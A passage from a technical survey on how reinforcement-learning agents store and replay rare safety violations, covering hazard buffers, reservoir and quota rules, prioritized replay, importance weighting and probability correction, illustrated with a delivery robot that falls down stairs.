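Isele and Cosgun credit earlier work by de Bruin's group with finding that when a system starts to succeed consistently, a small FIFO buffer fills with similar transitions, and the lack of errors among them can make learning diverge. The 2018 paper by de Bruin and colleagues shows a similar process step by step on a simulated pendulum. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth and then balance it upright. Swinging up clockwise and anticlockwise are equally good solutions.

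The FIFO buffer held the last 10,000 experiences (50 episodes), and the agent's exploration decreased steadily over the first 500 episodes. In the run shown in the paper, the policy could swing the pendulum up in either direction after 100 episodes. By episode 390 it had improved its swing-up in the preferred direction but could no longer swing up in the other. The preferred direction later changed a few times in quick succession, and the policy got worse until, at episode 507, it could no longer balance the pendulum. Keeping all 400,000 experiences and sampling those with large errors more often mostly prevented this.

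On a second task, where four electromagnets position a steel ball, training on the last 50 episodes instead worked better than training on everything, which limited the final performance. These two methods differ in both storage and sampling, so De Bruin and colleagues also varied the diversity of the data directly. They replaced a fraction of the incoming experiences with ones that started from random states or used random actions, and computed the outcomes from the true equations of the system. This made learning on the pendulum far more stable, especially with small buffers. On the magnet task, random states made performance significantly worse. The researchers suggest this happened because the magnets' forces vary so sharply with position that the network needs all its accuracy for the positions the policy visits.

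Keeping old failures can therefore reduce performance, by an amount that depends on how easily the network can fit the hazardous states together with the ordinary ones. A designer may well accept some loss of speed in exchange for fewer falls. The age of the data seems to matter less. When the researchers left some of the artificial experiences in the buffer for much longer, they saw no harm on the magnet task, and they saw harm on the pendulum task only when old states were paired with random actions.

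### Surprise in language models

A surprise rule did well in a later experiment, *SuRe* (Hazard, Fountas and colleagues, 2025), which trained a language model, T5, on a sequence of text-classification datasets. The rule stored the training texts with the highest average negative log-likelihood per token, a measure that rises as the model gives a text a lower probability. On a benchmark of 15 datasets, the model's average accuracy after the last one was 72.1%, compared with 69.1% with reservoir sampling.

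However, their method does two things at once. It prefers surprising texts, and it also gives every dataset an equal quota in the store, which requires knowing where one task ends and the next begins. Hazard and colleagues separated the two by adding a buffer with the same equal quotas and a random choice within each. The figures are average accuracies in per cent:

| Texts in store | Random, no quotas | Random, equal quotas | Most surprising, equal quotas |
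|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 69.8 | 71.5 | 71.4 |
| 300 | 70.6 | 72.3 | 73.0 |
| 500 | 69.1 | 72.4 | 73.1 |
| 1,500 | 70.7 | 73.0 | 74.6 |

Switching from no quotas to equal quotas adds 1.7 to 3.3 points. Choosing texts by surprise then adds at most another 1.5 points, and nothing in the smallest buffer. Part of the gain from quotas may come from timing, because the buffers with quotas added new texts at the end of each task, while the buffer without quotas added them as they arrived. Even so, most of the improvement over plain random storage seems to have little to do with surprise.

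The quotas probably explain much of the contrast with the driving results too. In Isele and Cosgun's design, all the tasks competed for the same slots, so transitions with large errors from one intersection could displace every transition from another, which equal quotas prevent. Crowding may also have affected SuRe when Hazard and colleagues computed surprise from the labels alone. Accuracy fell to 61.2%, and they suspect that the most surprising classes filled the buffer and kept other classes out.

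The scores also measure different things. A language model's surprise measures how far its prediction is from a fixed, correct text. In reinforcement learning, the target includes the network's own prediction for the next state, so a large error can mean that the target is wrong. SuRe also normally scores each text only once, and a variant that updated the scores at every replay did slightly worse (71.4%). Isele and Cosgun's digit-recognition test gives some support to the explanation that fixed targets help, since its labels are fixed and surprise worked relatively well. But fixed targets can't fully explain the difference, because Hazard and colleagues also cite a 2022 comparison by Araujo and colleagues in which surprise did poorly on language tasks.

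For a designer who wants to protect violations, these results suggest setting the quotas first and worrying about the score afterwards.

### Hazard buffers and quotas

A hazard buffer applies the quota idea to safety. It reserves slots for hazardous transitions, and only another hazardous transition can replace one. With 5,000 slots, the robot's store still holds all 5,000 falls after 500 million steps if the robot hasn't fallen again. The retention probability now depends only on the number of hazards, not on $t$, and that number grows slowly if training goes well.

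The approach steps also need slots. If each fall is stored with the nine steps before it, keeping everything takes 50,000 slots, and 5,000 slots hold only 500 complete sequences. The program can identify approach steps only after a fall, so it has to keep the last nine steps in a short queue and copy them into the hazard buffer when a positive cost arrives.

Ju and colleagues keep such a buffer for their four-legged robot's failures and a second one for safe transitions. A transition counts as unsafe if the robot fails within the next $H$ steps, so the steps leading up to each failure enter the unsafe buffer automatically. Each training batch draws 80% of its transitions from the unsafe buffer and the rest from the safe one. They say that keeping two buffers is common practice in safety learning.

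Ju and colleagues varied the horizon $H$ from 1 to 50 steps. A horizon of 25 steps, or half a second, gave the most consistent results under random pushes and noisy actions. At 50 steps the safety system became too cautious, which lowered the robot's return and sometimes its success rate. Since $H$ also determines how much of the run-up to a violation enters the unsafe buffer, this is evidence against storing very long run-ups. The evidence is weak because $H$ also changes what the critic has to predict. They did not compare two buffers with one, so their results don't show how much the separate unsafe buffer contributes. The racing experiment in *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* provides more direct evidence.

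A hazard buffer on its own can also bias the critic. After the robot has worked in the warehouse for a million steps, its FIFO buffer contains no office driving. The only office transitions left in its batches are then falls and approaches to falls, and the critic can fit them by predicting a high cost for anything that looks like the office. The remedy is to keep ordinary office driving too, which a reservoir of 50,000 slots does with little memory. The robot changed jobs halfway through a history of 10 million steps, so about 25,000 of the stored transitions come from the office, nearly all of them safe.

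Two rules from continual learning on imbalanced data combine the reservoir and the quota in one store. A class-balanced reservoir treats violations and safe steps as separate classes. When the store is full, a new transition from a smaller class replaces a random one from the largest class. A new transition from the largest class has to compete with its own kind, as in an ordinary reservoir. A partitioned reservoir instead sets a target share for each class $i$, based on the number $n_i$ seen so far:

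$$p_i=\frac{n_i^{\rho}}{\sum_j n_j^{\rho}}$$

With $\rho=1$ this is ordinary reservoir sampling, and with $\rho=0$ every class gets an equal share. The table shows the results of applying the three rules to the robot's 5,000 falls with a store of 50,000 slots.

| Total steps | Falls kept, ordinary reservoir | Falls kept, partitioned ($\rho=0.5$) | Falls kept, class-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 50 | 1,533 | 5,000 |
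| 10 million | 25 | 1,094 | 5,000 |
| 50 million | 5 | 495 | 5,000 |
| 500 million | 0.5 | 158 | 5,000 |

The partitioned rule only slows the loss of stored falls. After a hundred times as much driving, it has lost 90% of them, compared with 99% for the ordinary reservoir. The class-balanced rule keeps every fall until falls fill half the memory. Unlike a fixed quota, it leaves no slots empty while violations are few, but a dangerous early phase of training can push out up to half of the safe data.

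De Bruin and colleagues warn that a network may overfit to transitions that stay in the buffer permanently, so their rules choose what to overwrite partly at random.

### What the memory costs

The size of a transition depends almost entirely on the size of the state, because each transition contains two states, $s$ and $s'$. For a simulated walking robot whose state is a list of 105 numbers and whose action is a list of 8, a transition has $105+105+8+1+1=220$ numbers, including the reward and the cost. At four bytes each, that is 880 bytes. An agent that plays video games typically sees the last four screens as greyscale images of 84 by 84 pixels. At one byte per pixel, a state takes 28,224 bytes and a transition about 56 KB, or 64 times as much as the robot's.

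| Store | Transitions | 105-number state | Stacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls only | 5,000 | 4.4 MB | 282 MB |
| Falls with nine steps before each | 50,000 | 44 MB | 2.8 GB |
| FIFO buffer | 1 million | 880 MB | 56 GB |
| Archive of everything | 500 million | 440 GB | 28 TB |

A hazard buffer adds 0.5% to the memory used by the FIFO buffer, which the agent needs anyway, if it stores only the falls, and 5% if it also stores the approaches. It is therefore reasonable to protect violations even when there is too little memory to archive everything.

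A buffer can save memory without losing information by storing repeated data only once. In consecutive transitions, the $s'$ of one step is the $s$ of the next. A ten-step sequence of images contains only 14 different screens, so storing each once takes 99 KB instead of 564 KB. For the 105-number state, the same method saves 43%. It works only if the buffer keeps whole sequences, which a hazard buffer should do anyway.

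Saving more memory requires merging transitions. *Map-based experience replay* (Hafez, Immisch and colleagues, 2023) replaces the buffer with a network of nodes and arrows. Each node represents a group of similar states. Each arrow represents a move from one node to another and stores a count, an average action and an average reward. When a new state arrives, the program finds the nearest node. If that node is too far away, the state becomes a new node. Otherwise, the program shifts the node slightly towards the state and updates the averages. To produce a training sample, it picks a node at random and follows one of its arrows, chosen with probability proportional to the arrow's count.

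The researchers tested this on four simulated control tasks with 100,000 steps each and report 40–80% less memory with small losses in performance. Their discussion more cautiously calls a reduction of about 20–40% feasible without much harm. The results varied a lot between tasks. A simple reaching arm performed as well with about 20% of the memory as with all of it. On a balancing task, performance stayed close to normal with 75% of the memory, dropped at 30% with large differences between runs, and collapsed at 15%. Training took 2 to more than 22 times as long, mostly because finding the nearest node is slow.

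Averaging is a serious problem for violations. The method gives the newest value a weight of 0.7 and the old average 0.3. Suppose it handled cost the way it handles reward, and a fall shared its arrow with some safe passes close to the edge. The arrow's cost would be 1 after the fall, 0.3 after one safe pass, 0.09 after two and 0.002 after five, so the memory of the fall would be gone even though the arrow remained. Averaging actions also causes trouble, because if the robot has passed a pillar on the left and on the right, the average action drives straight into it. Hafez and colleagues suspect that such unrealistic samples explain the losses at high compression, and suggest using the map only to select representative samples, without merging values. That version would suit a hazard buffer better. They did not test the method on safety costs, and they leave sequences of tasks to future work.

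### What to drop when the quota is full

A hazard buffer only postpones the choice of which violations to keep, because enough violations will fill it. Suppose the robot has fallen down the office stairs 20,000 times and off a loading ramp 20 times, and the buffer has 5,000 slots for falls. A FIFO buffer will have discarded the ramp falls if they came first. With reservoir sampling, each fall has about a 25% chance of being kept, so five ramp falls remain on average. That is tolerable here, but the dilution problem recurs within the hazard buffer, where fewer examples of the rarer types of hazard survive.

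Separate quotas for each place or type of violation would keep all 20 ramp falls, and SuRe already uses equal quotas per task. Quotas by type require a person or program to label the violations. Without labels, selecting for coverage is a reasonable substitute. Its main drawback, that it might delete a fall and keep a nearby safe step, can't occur in a buffer that holds only falls. With 20,000 falls down the same stairs, most of what it deletes will be near-duplicates.

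When costs differ in size, ranking violations by severity can discard small ones that matter. The limit $d$ applies to total cost, so a policy can exceed it through many scrapes against a wall as well as through one fall. If the buffer drops the scrapes first, the critic can no longer train on them.

Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, rank forbidden states by how confidently a network classifies them. Their problem is slightly different because the agent isn't given the constraint. The network has to infer it by comparing an expert's demonstrations with trajectories that earn more reward than the expert did, presumably by entering forbidden states. It gives each state a score between 0 and 1, with low scores for states that are probably forbidden. The network may forget a forbidden area once the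 policy avoids it, so after each round of training, the method stores the lowest-scoring fraction of the states classified as forbidden (between a fifth and a half, depending on the task) for all later rounds.

Peng and Billard ran the method with and without this memory on three simulated tasks, five times each. The memory clearly helped on a task with an irregular obstacle, where the accuracy of the learned constraint kept oscillating after 2 million steps without it. It helped only slightly on a task with a single straight wall, which they attribute to the simplicity of the constraint. Each run had a single constraint to learn, so the forgetting came from the policy's improvement, not from a change of task.

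Peng and Billard chose the most certain states to save memory and to stop the forbidden area from growing too large. The drawback is that the store holds the middle of the forbidden area and little of its edge. The robot has many records of being halfway down the stairs and few of the last half-metre of floor, where it can still brake. Elsewhere in the paper, they remark that errors near the boundary generally matter more than errors deep inside. Ranking by certainty is safer when the labels are guesses, as theirs are. When a recorded cost shows that a violation happened, there is less reason to avoid the boundary, and a buffer can cover it by keeping the whole approach to each fall.

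Stored violations should be deleted when the hazard no longer exists. Tomashevskiy's point that constraints can go out of date applies to them too. If the office fits a gate across the staircase, replaying the old falls teaches the robot to avoid a corridor that is now safe. None of the scores above would reliably remove these falls, and scoring by surprise would favor keeping them. Once the critic has learned from new data that the corridor is harmless, an old fall there produces a large error, so it ranks among the most valuable transitions in the store. Deleting it takes a person, or a program with a record of what has changed in the building.

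## How often to replay violations, and how to correct for it

A stored violation influences the agent only when the algorithm samples it for a training batch, and uniform sampling from a large replay buffer almost never picks one. Designers can make the algorithm sample violations more often than uniform sampling would. The network may then memorize the few violations in the buffer, and the batches overstate how often violations happen.

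### Prioritized replay

The best-known way of drawing unevenly comes from Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, who took the contents of the buffer as given and changed only the draws. Each transition $i$ has a priority

$$p_i=|\delta_i|+\epsilon,$$

where $\delta_i$ is the temporal-difference error from the last time the algorithm trained on that transition, and the small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every priority above zero. The probability of drawing it is

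$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}.$$

Draws are uniform when $\alpha=0$ and proportional to priority when $\alpha=1$. A new transition has no recorded error, so it enters with the highest priority in the buffer. A second version sorts the buffer by error and sets each transition's priority to 1 divided by its rank, which limits the influence of outliers.

Uneven drawing changes the average that the network learns. To compensate, the algorithm multiplies each transition's update by an importance weight,

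$$w_i=\big(N\cdot P(i)\big)^{-\beta},$$

where $N$ is the number of transitions in the buffer. A transition that the algorithm draws ten times as often as under uniform sampling has $N\cdot P(i)=10$, so with $\beta=1$ each draw counts for a tenth. Schaul and colleagues divide all weights by the largest one for stability. They start with $\beta$ at 0.4 or 0.5 and raise it to 1 by the end of training, on the view that bias matters most when learning is about to settle.

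*Prioritized Experience Replay* tested the method on Atari video games. With rank-based priorities, DQN scored higher on 41 of 49 games, and its median score rose from 48% to 106%, on a scale where random play is 0% and a human player is 100%. The paper remains a standard starting point. For example, *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on the same two formulas to train language models. But the Atari scores measure how fast and how well an agent learns a game, so they are weak evidence of whether it remembers a hazard it no longer encounters.

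### Why a learned hazard loses its priority

Suppose an ordinary step in the office has an error of 0.01 and a new fall has an error of 1. With $\alpha=0.6$, the algorithm draws the fall $100^{0.6}\approx 16$ times as often as an ordinary step. If falls make up 0.1% of the buffer, a batch of 256 contains about four on average, compared with 0.256 under uniform sampling.

The fall loses this advantage once the critic predicts it correctly, just as it loses its place in a store that selects by surprise. When its prediction error is 0.001, the algorithm draws the fall a quarter as often as an ordinary step. One batch in 16 then contains a fall, which is fewer than with uniform sampling.

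Low priority is partly justified, because the critic needs little practice on what it already predicts well. But if the prediction drifts, the priority rises only after the algorithm draws the transition again and updates its recorded error. In the archive of 500 million steps, a given fall with this low priority goes nearly 8 million updates, on average, before its next draw. Until then its recorded error stays at 0.001, whatever has happened to the critic. Schaul and colleagues describe this problem for a simpler version that always draws the largest error, and note that in a FIFO buffer a long delay effectively means the transition is never replayed. Drawing at random shortens the delay but doesn't eliminate it.

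The critic's error also doesn't measure drift in the policy. Off-policy algorithms usually train the policy on states from the same batches as the critic. If these batches contain few approaches to the stairs, the policy is rarely trained to slow down there, even while the critic's predictions remain accurate. This may be why prioritized replay did not protect the obstacle-course agents in *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay*.

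However, some evidence suggests that prioritizing examples by error can pick out rare ones without anyone labelling them as rare. Schaul and colleagues removed 99% of the training images of the digits 0 to 4 from a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested the network on all digits equally. Prioritized sampling beat uniform sampling and came close to a network trained with the errors on the rare digits multiplied by 100. But the dataset was fixed, so no examples disappeared, and the network did not have to learn a second task after the first.

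Their appendix describes a staleness bonus, which suits hazards better. It raises a transition's priority the longer the algorithm goes without drawing it, so every transition is eventually replayed. However, if the archive keeps growing, the wait between replays also grows.

### Priority by cost and fixed hazard shares

The Atari experiments prioritized replay by errors in predicted reward. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) also uses errors in predicted cost, because its risk costs were close to zero most of the time with occasional spikes, which uniform replay underrepresented. Its priority is a weighted combination of the reward critic's error and the cost critic's error, with weights that change during training. This combination raises the priority of experiences whose cost the critic predicts badly, but a well-predicted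 fall still loses its priority.

Using the recorded cost as the priority solves that problem, because the cost of an old fall never changes, but it doesn't solve dilution. If each fall counts as much as 333 safe steps, falls make up a quarter of each batch at the end of office training, but that share shrinks as the archive fills with more safe steps. A fixed hazard share avoids this by reserving a set fraction of every batch for hazardous transitions. The table gives the percentage of falls in an average batch from the archive. Its second column assumes errors of 0.001 for falls and 0.01 for other steps.

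| Total steps | Uniform | Priority by error, once learned | Priority by cost | Fixed hazard share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.1% | 0.025% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 million | 0.05% | 0.013% | 14% | 25% |
| 50 million | 0.01% | 0.0025% | 3.2% | 25% |
| 500 million | 0.001% | 0.00025% | 0.33% | 25% |

Sampling fixed shares of different kinds of experience predates prioritized replay. Schaul and colleagues cite a method by Narasimhan and colleagues, also from 2015, that sorts experience into positive and negative rewards and draws a fixed fraction from each group. They object that this works only where experience divides naturally into positive and negative, but a cost signal provides such a division.

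Some designers vary the share of replayed episodes in each batch as training proceeds. *Safe Obstacle-Free Guidance of Space Manipulators in Debris Removal Missions* (2025) draws part of each batch from a buffer of the most successful episodes. That part is largest while the recent success rate is below 40%, then shrinks steadily to zero as the rate rises to 80%. This schedule makes sense for successes, because a competent agent produces many of them. It would be backwards for falls, because the robot would stop replaying old falls just when it stopped having new ones.

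The published share of replay given to violations ranges from 1% in the Gran Turismo racing experiment to 80% in the work of Ju and colleagues. A larger share does not guarantee success. Lipton and colleagues tried oversampling, and it failed.

### Fifty falls or five thousand

Suppose falls fill a quarter of each batch of 256, and the robot's store has 50,000 slots. After 5 million steps, an ordinary reservoir holds 50 falls. The algorithm draws each of them $64/50=1.28$ times per update, which is 250 times the uniform rate. A class-balanced store holds all 5,000 falls, so the algorithm draws each one at only 2.5 times the uniform rate.

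After 100,000 updates, the network has trained on each of the 50 falls 128,000 times, while the standard DQN agent trains on each transition about eight times. With so much repetition, a network can fit the 50 falls using details unrelated to stairs, such as the afternoon light in the office, and then fail to recognize a staircase at night. The training curves won't show this, because the error on the stored falls will be close to zero. A designer can check for it by keeping ten falls out of training and comparing the critic's predictions for them with its predictions for the other 40.

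Similar warnings come from other applications. Schaul and colleagues chose random draws partly because always drawing the examples with the largest errors concentrates training on a small subset and encourages overfitting. *Progression Cognition Reinforcement Learning with Prioritized Experience for Multi-Vehicle Pursuit* (2023) makes the same point about its own priorities. The agent in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening* (2026) learns partly from examples produced by a fixed set of heuristics. Standard prioritized replay can draw these too often, so the method gives higher priority to the agent's own exploration. A hazard buffer could be overused in a similar way after the robot leaves the office, because its contents no longer change.

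With $K$ falls in a store of $N$ transitions and a hazard share $s$, the algorithm draws each fall $sN/K$ times as often as under uniform sampling. A designer can set a limit on this factor and calculate the share from the number of falls. If the limit is 10, 50 falls allow a share of 1%, or 2.56 falls per batch. Even a 1% share was enough to reduce corner-cutting in the racing experiment. The right limit depends on the network and on how varied the falls are, since 50 falls may all be down the same stairs.

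Such small collections do occur. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (2026) studies agents that learn from existing data with either no unsafe transitions or at most 100.

### What oversampling does to the critic

Storing more falls reduces overfitting but not bias. Even with 5,000 falls stored, falls still make up a quarter of each batch, compared with 0.1% of the robot's driving in the office.

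Oversampling violations distorts the cost critic more when the same action in the same state only sometimes causes a violation. Driving straight over the top stair always ends in a fall, so the correct prediction is 1 however often the algorithm draws that example. But suppose the robot sometimes passes half a metre from the edge, and a wheel slips and sends it down the stairs once in 1,000 passes. The correct prediction is then 0.001, but if falls make up a quarter of the examples of this pass in the batches, the critic learns to predict 0.25. The targets for earlier steps are computed from this prediction, so the critic also overestimates the cost of positions further back along the corridor.

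Importance weights can remove this bias. In the store with 50 falls, each fall has $N\cdot P(i)=250$, so at $\beta=1$ its weight is 1/250, while a safe step has a weight of about 1.33. The 64 falls in a batch then have a total weight of 0.256, which equals the average number of falls in a uniformly sampled batch. At $\beta=0.4$, falls make up about 3.2% of the batch's total weight.

Full correction therefore removes the emphasis along with the bias. It still has one benefit, because the falls contribute a small update in every batch instead of a large one in every fourth or fifth. When Schaul and colleagues used full correction throughout training on a few Atari games, it slowed early learning compared with uncorrected prioritized replay but lowered the risk of settling too soon on a poor policy. It also did better than uniform sampling on average. These results don't show whether small,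 steady updates are enough to preserve a safety constraint. The usual schedule, in which $\beta$ reaches 1 at the end of training, also removes the emphasis on falls when new ones are rarest.

The weights correct for uneven drawing but not for uneven storage. In a class-balanced store with 5,000 falls in 50,000 slots, full correction brings the falls back to 10% of the total weight, which is their share of the store but still 100 times their share of the robot's driving.

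### Correcting a probability

Some safety systems use a classifier that outputs the probability of an imminent failure. Here a designer can keep the high hazard share during training and correct the output afterwards. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a fall are the base odds multiplied by the strength of the evidence in the current state. Training with a hazard share $s$ replaces the true base odds, $\pi/(1-\pi)$, with $s/(1-s)$. The correction swaps them back. If the classifier outputs $q$, the corrected probability is

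$$p=\frac{q\,\pi/s}{q\,\pi/s+(1-q)(1-\pi)/(1-s)}.$$

This is an old problem in statistics. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, warn that a classifier's probabilities are not valid for real-world data if the class rates in its training set differ from those in the real world. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) explains that raising a class's share in training raises its predicted probability, so the classifier assigns more cases to that class. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for when designers discard part of the common class, and credits Dal Pozzolo and colleagues (2015) with deriving it.

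The table shows what an output of 0.9 means for different hazard shares and true rates.

| Hazard share in training | True rate 0.1% | True rate 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 45% |
| 25% | 2.6% | 21% |
| 50% | 0.9% | 8.3% |
| 80% | 0.2% | 2.2% |

The formula needs the true rate, which drops as the robot learns and isn't known for the hospital in advance. An estimate may be good enough. In a simple two-class example in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021), correcting with estimated rates worked almost identically to correcting with the exact ones.

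The hazardous examples in training must also be typical of real hazards, which is a harder condition to meet. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) tested the correction on classifiers trained with SMOTE, a method that creates artificial examples of the rare class by interpolating between real ones. Calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, did not improve (0.090 before and 0.096 after), and on one dataset it rose from 0.035 to 0.082. The formula assumes that only the class rates have changed, but SMOTE also changes what the rare class looks like. By the same reasoning, the correction would still work if the stored falls were a random sample, but storage rules that favour unusual or clear-cut falls would make the correction inaccurate.

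*Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* points out that the formula carries over any errors the classifier makes, even with typical examples and the right rate. The formula also doesn't apply directly to a cost critic, because the critic predicts a discounted sum built from its own later predictions.

### How much overcaution the robot can afford

In the earlier example, a shortcut saved time worth 2 units per delivery, and each fall carried a penalty of $\lambda=50$. The shortcut is therefore worth taking if it leads to a fall in less than 4% of deliveries. Suppose the office adds a kerb that cuts this risk to 0.1%. The expected penalty is now 0.05, so the robot should take the shortcut. But a classifier trained with a hazard share of 50% outputs 0.5 whenever the evidence favours neither outcome. Without correction, that output gives an expected penalty of 25, and the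 robot avoids the shortcut.

This mistake reduces the return by 2 units per delivery, which many owners would accept for safety. But if the only lift is next to the staircase, the robot has no other route and delivers nothing. Overcaution is acceptable where the robot has an alternative that lowers the return only slightly, such as a detour or a slower approach. It also does less harm if the network can clearly separate hazardous states from safe ones. The network's outputs for ordinary corridors are then close to zero at any hazard share, and it overestimates the danger only in a strip near the edge.

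The Lagrange multiplier offsets some of the overcaution. If the algorithm updates $\lambda$ from a count of actual falls, an overcautious robot stays below its limit and $\lambda$ drops. This would cancel the bias completely if the critic overestimated every cost by the same factor. But it overestimates the cost of the risky pass 250-fold and predicts the cost of driving over the edge correctly, so a $\lambda$ low enough to make the pass acceptable penalizes a certain fall too little.

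Predicted costs can also be too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies underestimated costs as a key factor in constraint violations during training. Its method stores unsafe states the agent has visited, adds an extra cost when the agent returns to such regions, and takes a further step to control the resulting bias. It reports significantly fewer violations with comparable performance. A moderate upward bias from oversampling may therefore only offset an existing error. A designer has to compare predicted falls with actual falls to find out.

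### Using the bias on purpose

Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, treat the bias as a tool. Their agent uses Q-learning with a table of values instead of a network. At each iteration it replays a stored transition with probability $v$ and otherwise acts in the environment and learns from the result. The replay favours state-action pairs whose immediate reward varies a lot, and among the outcomes of each pair it favours the lowest rewards:

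$$w(s,a,s',r)\ \propto\ \mathrm{Var}\big(r(s,a)\big)\cdot\frac{e^{-\beta r}}{\sum_{r'}e^{-\beta r'}},$$

spread evenly over the next states seen with that reward. Here $\beta$ sets how strongly replay favours bad outcomes and has nothing to do with the exponent in importance weights.

One of their test worlds contains moves that give a reward of 100 with probability 0.6 and −100 with probability 0.4, for an average of 20. If half of the updates for such a move are replays, and nearly all of those replay the loss, the agent learns an average of about $0.5\times 20+0.5\times(-100)=-40$. An ordinary move gives a reward of −1, so a detour now looks better. The agent has become risk-averse, although its objective is still to maximize expected reward.

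Szlak and Shamir prove that the learned values converge if the replay probabilities converge, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the agent keeps trying every action in every state it visits infinitely often. The values converge to the solution of a changed problem, in which bad outcomes are more likely than in reality.

The second result gives a condition for the policy to switch from a risky action to a safer one. It assumes that a single state-action pair accounts for nearly all the reward variance in the environment, and that replay concentrates on its worst outcome. Leaving aside differences in what happens afterwards, the agent switches if the risky action's advantage is smaller than

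$$v\,\big(R-r_{\min}\big),$$

where $R$ is its average reward and $r_{\min}$ its worst. With $v=0.5$ and the move above, that is $0.5\times(20+100)=60$.

The experiments fall outside these assumptions because several moves in the test world are equally variable. They used two small grids, the one above and one with a cliff beside the shortest path. Each move had a 10% chance of going in a random direction. Ordinary Q-learning took the risky path in both grids, while biased replay took a longer, safer one. Two earlier risk-averse methods each succeeded on only one grid.

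This supports using biased replay to avoid gambles, but it doesn't test forgetting, because updating one entry in a table leaves the others unchanged. The rule would also never replay the parcel robot's clearest hazard, driving over the top stair, because the result is always the same and its variance is therefore zero. A neural network could forget that hazard without replay.

### Selecting situations instead of outcomes

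The bias comes from selecting transitions by how they turned out. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) selects them by situation instead. It trains simulated cars to provoke crashes with an autonomous vehicle, so that testers can estimate the vehicle's crash rate with fewer tests. Most moments in traffic are irrelevant to crashes, so the method removes those moments from the training data and connects the rest as if they were consecutive.

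In one experiment, a network controlled the eight cars closest to the vehicle and earned a reward of 20 for each crash. The method removed 99.3% of all steps, including every step of 80.5% of the episodes. Trained with PPO on the remaining steps, the network learned to cause more crashes, while PPO made no progress when trained on all the data.

Feng and colleagues call a state uncritical if no choice of action there changes the expected outcome. They prove that dropping such states leaves the average policy gradient (the direction in which PPO adjusts the policy) unchanged and never increases its variance. When all actions are equally good, the adjustments for and against each action cancel out on average, so these states add only noise. They also show that the variance falls in proportion to the number of steps removed, which would be 99.3% here, if the gradient terms are about as large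 in critical states as in uncritical ones. They consider this assumption valid early in training, when the network's values are still random. In practice, they identify critical states with an approximate measure of the crash risk over the next second or so.

For the robot, selecting by situation would mean drawing all steps near the staircase more often, whether or not they ended in a fall. Suppose 2% of its office driving steps, including all the falls, are within two metres of the stairs. If these steps fill a quarter of each batch, a batch contains 3.2 falls on average instead of 0.256. Falls still make up 5% of the steps near the stairs, as they do in reality, so the critic's estimate for the risky pass stays at 0.001. The drawbacks are that a batch contains fewer falls than the 64 it would have with a hazard share of a quarter, and that the designer needs a way to recognize risky situations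 before anything goes wrong. Feng and colleagues discard the rest of the driving data, but the robot has to keep its own because its critic must also learn that ordinary corridors are safe.

Their work also shows that importance weights can work on a large scale. In the two-lane highway simulation, the trained cars caused crashes in 0.32% of tests, about 20,000 times the natural rate of $1.58\times10^{-7}$. After weighting each crash by how likely it would have been in normal traffic, the researchers recovered the natural rate within the precision of the experiment. This took about 91,000 tests, compared with 190 million in ordinary simulation. The weights worked because the researchers knew the probability of every manoeuvre both in normal traffic and in traffic with the trained cars. They used the weights only to measure the autonomous vehicle's safety, and left training it on the generated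 near misses to future study.

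## What a replayed violation should teach

A stored fall records a mistake. Replaying it can teach the robot that driving over the top stair is harmful, or it can teach the robot to do it again, depending on the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Designers can use the record in four main ways: to update a value function (a prediction of future reward), to update a cost critic, to train a classifier that recognizes danger, or to make the policy copy its earlier behaviour.

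### Value functions and cost critics

Q-learning, the method behind DQN, trains a value function towards the target $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$, where $r$ includes any penalty for falling. The cost critic's target has a similar form. Both networks take the recorded action as an input, so a replayed fall has its full effect however unlikely the policy is to choose that action now. If the predicted cost of driving over the stair has drifted from 1 to 0.3, the error is 0.7 whether the policy would do it half the time or once in a million. This holds for one-step targets. A target that adds up several recorded steps also includes the results of the old policy's later actions, and the algorithm has to correct for those.

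A separate cost critic helps when the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$, the weight on cost, changes. In the warehouse, $\lambda$ drops to zero. If the algorithm computes the reward as $r-\lambda c$ with the current $\lambda$, replaying a fall then trains the value function to count only the lost deliveries. The cost critic still receives a target of 1 for the fall, so the algorithm can use its prediction when $\lambda$ rises again.

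*Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) points out that old data can also make a critic too pessimistic. Suppose that early in training the robot braked just short of the top stair and then drove over it anyway. If the target uses the recorded next action, braking gets a predicted cost of 0.9. If the target instead uses the next action the current policy would choose, and that action is to turn away, the target is close to 0. Choosing $a'$ from the current policy therefore removes much of this bias, provided that the critic already predicts the cost of turning away correctly.

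Such errors matter more in cost estimates than in reward estimates. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains that adding the same error to every policy's estimated reward doesn't change which policy looks best, but a constrained algorithm compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit. A small underestimate of cost can therefore lead to unsafe behaviour, and an overestimate to too much caution.

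### Intrinsic fear

Lipton and colleagues designed a toy problem, Adventure Seeker, in which a DQN agent keeps returning to a catastrophe it had learned to avoid. The agent stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each turn it moves 0.01 to the left or right, plus random noise of about the same size, and receives a reward equal to its position. If it goes past either end, it falls off and the episode ends. The solution is to move right when the agent is below a certain height and left when it is above that height. DQN quickly learned a good policy, but with further training it ended up always moving right.

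Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network called the fear model. It estimates the probability $F(s)$ that state $s$ will lead to a catastrophe within $k_r$ steps, a number they call the fear radius. Training works as follows:

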